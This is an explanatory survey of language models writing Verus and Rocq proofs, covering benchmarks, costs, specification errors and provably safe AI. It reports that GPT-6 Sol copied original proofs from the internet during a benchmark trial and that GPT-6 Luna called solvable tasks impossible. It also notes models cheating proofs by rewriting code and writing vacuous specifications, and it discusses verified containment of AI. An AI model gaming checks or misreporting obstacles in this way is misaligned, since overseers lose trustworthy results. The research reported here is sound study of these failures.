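ExVerus, the tool from the rerun of AutoVerus, gives the model more information about why a proof failed. Verus's message may show only that an invariant did not hold at the end of a pass through the loop. ExVerus has the model write a short script that uses the solver to find concrete values that break the invariant. In Donaldson's loop, x = 1, y = 2 and z = 2 would break `x != y`, since x and y are both 2 after the pass. The loop can never reach those values, so the model should keep the invariant and add `y != z` and `z != x`. If the loop could reach them, the invariant would be false and the model would have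 to replace it.

With Sonnet 4.5, the simple repair loop scored 84% on Verus-Bench and ExVerus, by Yang, Sun and colleagues, scored 88%. On 68 harder tasks from HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, the loop scored 29% and ExVerus scored 41%. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ExVerus cost 4 cents per task and AutoVerus cost 17 cents. ExVerus has so far been used on small programs, and the team did not test it on VeruSAGE-Bench.

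VeriStruct has a larger task than the other tools because it writes specifications as well as proofs, and does so for whole data-structure modules. It was tested on 11 modules with 129 functions in total. Its successes are not comparable with those on Verus-Bench, since VeriStruct also determines part of what it proves.

### Taking the human proof away in stages

Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SEVERUS*, tested newer models and removed lemmas gradually, rather than all at once as in the earlier tests without lemmas. They took a finished project, picked a result that nothing else in the project depends on, and deleted more and more of the proofs it relies on. The agent has to prove one missing lemma at the first level, and by the last level it has to prove the result with none of the original lemmas. A function that checks whether a list is sorted, with no number appearing more than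 twice, has 17 supporting lemmas and gives 24 levels.

In November 2026 they reported results for 60 such targets from six projects, with a limit of $5 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, solved the last level for 52 of the 60, but it could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels. The second figure is lower because the eight targets it failed have many levels. Each has at least 86, and the largest, a theorem about Anvil's controllers, has 894, where Sol reliably got as far as level 23.

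The 35% therefore depends heavily on a few enormous theorems, and the 52 out of 60 depends on many short ones. Silva and colleagues' count of missing lemmas is easier to interpret. Sol solved 95% of levels when only a few lemmas were missing, 70% when more than about 16 were missing, and 21% in the group with the most missing. It restated only 11% of the deleted lemmas and usually divided up the proof differently.

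Sol might have solved more with a higher spending limit, since 88 of its 107 failed attempts ended at the $5 limit. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna never reached the limit and usually ended its attempts itself. In 17 failures it labeled the task impossible, although the original project contained a proof. Luna still solved the last level for 49 targets and matched Sol's 35%, at about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, tested only on the largest target of each project, solved no level that either GPT-6 model missed.

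Public benchmarks are becoming harder to protect as agents improve. In 11 attempts during a trial run, Sol downloaded the original projects and copied their proofs. Silva and colleagues threw out those results and cut off its internet access.

### Choosing a method

For a short function with one or two loops, a cheap model given Verus's error messages is usually enough, and counterexamples are worth adding when the model can't complete the proof. This approach costs cents. AutoVerus is hard to recommend now because a simpler iterative method does better on AutoVerus's own benchmark.

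For system code whose lemmas are already in place, it is sensible to try a less expensive model first and use a more expensive one only on the tasks that fail, which Verus identifies. Among the models in the table, GPT-5 in VeruSAGE proved more than half of the tasks for less than a dollar per proof. Moving every task from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 costs about $62 for each additional proof. The stronger model should probably start from scratch instead of continuing the weaker model's proof. In two trials, using Sonnet to finish proofs that o4-mini had begun cost $13.70 and $18.20, compared with $0.81 and $14.70 for the same tasks from scratch.

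A team with thousands of proofs to write, and the means to train a model, may prefer something like VeruSyn. In a large repository, it helps to gather the relevant definitions first, as KVerus does. When Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues let Sonnet search the whole Atmosphere repository, one task cost more than $40 and produced no proof, although Sonnet had completed the same task when given a single prepared file.

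These prices are already out of date. Luna's successful attempts cost a median of $0.49 on levels with at least 16 missing lemmas. Opus 4.5 averaged $52, though on different tasks and with failures included. The gap is still large enough to suggest trying a recent cheap model before building a pipeline around an old one. For the biggest theorems, a larger budget may help less than having an expert write down the main lemmas and leave the agent to prove them.

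## What a passed proof guarantees, and the case for provably safe systems

A passed proof shows that a function meets its specification, provided that Verus and everything it relies on work correctly. Anyone depending on the proof should ask whether the specification captures what the function is meant to do, and what else must be correct for the proof to hold. AutoVerus leaves both questions to its user because it starts from a specification somebody else wrote.

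### Does the specification capture what people meant?

Failed proofs expose some mistakes in specifications. Every attempt to prove the false Atmosphere lemma failed, for example, because the list [1, 1] is a counterexample. Whenever code doesn't do everything its specification requires, Verus rejects the file, and someone has to find out why.

A specification that is too weak gives no such warning, because the proof succeeds. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model-written specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection holds [1, 2] and [3], the list [9] meets this specification. Verus accepted the file, but it would also have accepted code that returned a made-up list of the right length.

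To find out how common such gaps are, Wang and colleagues collected 7,081 files in which Verus had accepted a model-written specification and its proof. The files came from five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, working on 762 small tasks that each had a reference specification. The team then used Verus to try to prove each model-written specification equivalent to the reference, meaning that their preconditions imply each other and so do their postconditions. Verus proved equivalence for 46.8% of the files.

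Some of the other specifications are correct. Verus can fail to prove something true, and the test compares postconditions even on inputs that the preconditions exclude, which makes it stricter than necessary. For about 1,700 files, or roughly a quarter of those accepted, the team had firmer evidence of a fault, usually a concrete input or output that the specification wrongly accepted or rejected. If the references are right, the share of faulty specifications is probably between a quarter and a little over half.

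The reference specifications can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36. One, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted model-written specifications for that function did. When the team added the missing condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 became provably equivalent to it.

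One of the comparisons involved AutoVerus, which the team adapted to write specifications as well as proofs. With GPT-4o, Verus accepted AutoVerus's files for 77.0% of tasks, against 73.4% for StarVerus, a tool designed to write both. But about 13% of AutoVerus's postconditions were true of any output, compared with fewer than 1% of StarVerus's. Such postconditions are easy to prove but guarantee nothing about the output. This is a good reason to distrust acceptance rates for any tool that writes specifications, though it isn't a fair test of AutoVerus, which wasn't designed to write them.

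In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested the step from plain English to a specification on 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Verus specifications normally can't be run, so the team extended a Verus feature that turns them into ordinary Rust functions. They then checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Some test cases were "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's solutions, and these exposed mistakes that the official tests missed.

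Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so on 51% to 58%, and open models on 21% to 26%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Newer models would probably do better, but the mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a function should find the first 20 in the sorted array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is at position 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only that the returned position holds a 20 also accepts position 3.

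Another model can review the specification, but it may miss problems. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that Agarwal and colleagues' tests caught. Tests can miss problems too, and when Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, their test cases exposed only 334. A reviewer can also test a specification by hand, by thinking of a wrong answer and checking whether the specification rules it out.

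Verus makes every verified caller of `octuple` prove that its input is in the range the precondition permits, but ordinary Rust code can still call `octuple(100)` because the running program doesn't check the precondition. A verified function inside an unverified program needs either a precondition that allows every input or a runtime check on inputs from unverified code.

### The trusted base

Even with a perfect specification, a passed proof guarantees correct behavior only if the verifier, the Z3 solver, the Rust compiler, the hardware and any library code that Verus has not checked all work correctly. When a program calls a function in Rust's standard library, Verus normally relies on a handwritten specification that the function has not been proved to meet.

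In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab showed that Rust's standard library contains memory-safety bugs. The lab used an AI vulnerability scanner and found bugs in both `core` and `std`, the library's two main parts (Bae, 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*). Rust normally prevents errors such as reading memory that the program has already released, but programmers can switch off some of the protections in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they must avoid such errors themselves. Much of the standard library uses these blocks. Some of the bugs let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behavior, meaning that Rust's rules no longer determine what the program will do.

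*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026), the lab's own version of the report, traces the bugs to three kinds of mistaken assumption in library code: that other code would not panic (Rust's term for stopping abruptly on an error), that whatever users plugged into the library was correct, and that the underlying system could be trusted. A Verus proof about a program that calls the library can inherit any of these assumptions. This matters only if the program uses a faulty function in a way that triggers the bug, but the proof gives no warning when it does.

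The compiler is another weak point. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that don't cause an obvious crash. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that one of them was to ask Claude to prove that safe Rust is in fact safe. The attempt produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory. The bug that allowed this had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

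Other verification tools have the same weakness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports a buffer overflow found by running a verified version of the compression library zlib on large numbers of generated inputs. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run, which the proof did not cover.

Bugs in the trusted base are probably rarer than bad specifications, and fixing one helps everyone who shares the base. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions. In that project, AI agents proved properties of xv6, a small operating system, running on a RISC-V processor. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one in the formal model of the processor and one in a tool that translates the model into Lean. For most users of Verus, the specification is the better place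 to start looking for mistakes.

### The argument for provably safe systems

Some researchers hope that machine-checked proofs can also help people keep control of very capable AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that the only way to keep that control is to build AI that provably meets requirements people have set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalizes the idea. Its framework needs a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification.

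Provably safe systems look feasible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about ordinary software. Nonsense written by a model does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

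The argument depends on at least four premises:

1. People can state what they mean by "safe" precisely enough for a machine to check it.
2. The model of the world is accurate enough for a proof about the model to hold in reality.
3. AI can produce the system and its proof at an acceptable cost.
4. The checker accepts only valid proofs of the right statement.

AutoVerus and its successors support the third premise, at least for ordinary code. In 2024 a pipeline built around GPT-4o could prove most small exercises, and by the end of 2025 a coding agent running Sonnet 4.5 could prove about four in five tasks from real systems. People supplied the specifications, and often the main lemmas, but the tools are clearly improving and prices are falling.

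The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Kleppmann has in mind a small checker that is itself verified. Lean and Rocq (the current name of Coq) fit this description, since a small kernel checks every step of a finished proof. Verus relies on Z3, a large program, and accepts its answer without a proof that a smaller program could check. The recorded cases of cheating also show that, even with a sound verifier, a second program has to confirm that the model proved the original statement about the original code.

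AutoVerus does not help with the first two premises. It assumes a correct specification, and its tasks involve no model of the world beyond the behavior of Rust programs. Yang and colleagues had the much narrower aim of making verified Rust easier to write. The two lines of work do overlap somewhat. Tegmark co-authored VeriCoding, a 2025 benchmark for verified programming that supplied 450 of the 762 tasks in VerusEval.

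### Can anyone specify harm in the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against the second premise. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. For many of the harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered disease, nobody has a model detailed enough to predict the outcome, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. Software is an unusually favorable case because a program's text nearly determines what it does.

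A tool like Verus could check that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set dose in an hour. Whether that dose is safe depends on the patient's body, the sensor and what the patient has eaten, and a proof of safety would need information about all of these from outside the code.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this. Their world model can be inexact, as long as it includes uncertainty and errs on the side of caution, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise of no harm. Another reply is to choose requirements that concern only what software does. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer's software refuses any order without a valid approval from a screening service looks like an ordinary verification task, even though proving that the synthesizer never makes a dangerous molecule may be hopeless.

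Both replies seem right, but both weaken the claim. The first makes safety depend on the model of the world being correct, and even the RISC-V model had a bug, although people design processors from written specifications. The second leaves the hard judgment about which molecules are dangerous to the screening service, where no proof covers it. The weaker claim is still useful, because attackers often get in through the kind of software fault that a proof can exclude, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that an AI system will do no harm.

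### Does verifying code verify a neural network?

A different objection is that the danger in an AI system lies outside its ordinary code. A language model consists of billions of numbers set during training, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Verus could check that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but the model's honesty, or its willingness to help with an attack, depends on the numbers. Nobody knows how to write a postcondition for "gives no harmful advice", so better proof-writing tools would have no statement to prove.

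Tegmark and Omohundro propose getting around this by using AI to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and then verify and run that code in place of the network. If this worked for large models, tools like AutoVerus would become very important. The results on Verus are not evidence either way, because every program in those experiments was ordinary code from the start.

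The more practical reply is to leave the network unverified and check its output. AutoVerus does this with GPT-4o, which doesn't need to be verified because Verus and Lynette check its drafts before the user gets them. The approach suits any output that has a clear specification and can wait for a check, such as code or a configuration file. It doesn't suit conversation, because the words affect people as soon as they read them.

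Verified software could also help contain an AI system whose behavior nobody can predict. For example, a verified operating system could keep the AI's process from accessing other programs and their data. But anyone relying on it for containment would have to check which properties the proof covers. The xv6 proofs establish that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly, but not that one process can't read another's information, which is probably the property that matters most for containment.

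### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

The largest recent project involved writing almost no specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, presented proofs written by Claude for 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzzing, which tests a library by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain small programs, called fuzz harnesses, that pass these inputs to the library.

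*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned such tests into theorems. The project compiled each library and its harness into a single RISC-V program and automatically generated the claim that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checked it. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the claim for the patched version. Claude could easily cheat by rewriting a program so that it can't crash, so the project penalized patches and logged them for audit.

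This produced proofs for 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes that fuzzing would rarely reach. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It is stronger evidence for the third premise than anything done with Verus, because the code is widely used and nobody wrote it with verification in mind.

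The theorems cover only single-threaded programs on a modeled RISC-V processor with a modeled version of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, where the compiled program is different and the proof doesn't directly apply.

Lim and colleagues' more basic criticism is that a harness usually calls a library in only one way. They constructed a small example library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. When a program asks for bytes, the library compares the request with the stream's total size instead of with what is left. If the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem about it is true and the proof passes.

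Their remedy is a harness that can turn its input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about that harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. Lim and colleagues have published such harnesses for 29 libraries, but left the proofs as a challenge for others. These proofs are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

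Some of Anthropic's proofs showed more than the absence of crashes. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format. A public standard is about the best specification one can hope for, since many people have read it and built software from it, but most software has no comparable specification.

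### Having people approve the intent

For code without a standard, somebody has to decide what it should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this has become the hard part now that proofs take less effort to produce. They write for Runtime Verification, a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the results on specifications also support it. Their example is a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software package into Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but such a run doesn't show that the package is correct, because the proofs are about the model's own translation and specification. Verus avoids the translation problem by checking the Rust code itself, but the specification can still be wrong.

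GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, tries to address this by changing what people review. A planning agent reads the code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in plain language, such as "only administrators receive administrator tokens." Two reviewers must approve the record. The kit then turns whatever it can into Verus specifications, has a model write the proof, and uses tests for parts that a proof can't cover, such as a third-party cryptography library. If the specification contradicts itself, the question goes back to the team.

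GitHub Next involves people because, it says, a model left to write its own specification tends to choose statements that rule out almost nothing, which it calls "vibe verification". This matches Wang and colleagues' measurements of always-true postconditions in AutoVerus. Human involvement in the specification also makes PDD Kit a sensible partner for AutoVerus, which writes proofs but takes the specification as given.

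The weakest step is the translation. Reviewers approve a sentence in English, but Verus checks a formula that a model helped derive from it. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the best model got this step wrong on more than one problem in five, though no reviewers were there to question it. The kit also has a language model look for gaps, which should catch some errors, but model judges missed about a quarter of the failures in the same tests. For code where a mistake would have serious consequences, at least one reviewer should probably be able to read an `ensures` clause and notice that it allows the list, even though GitHub Next promises that users need no background in formal methods [9].
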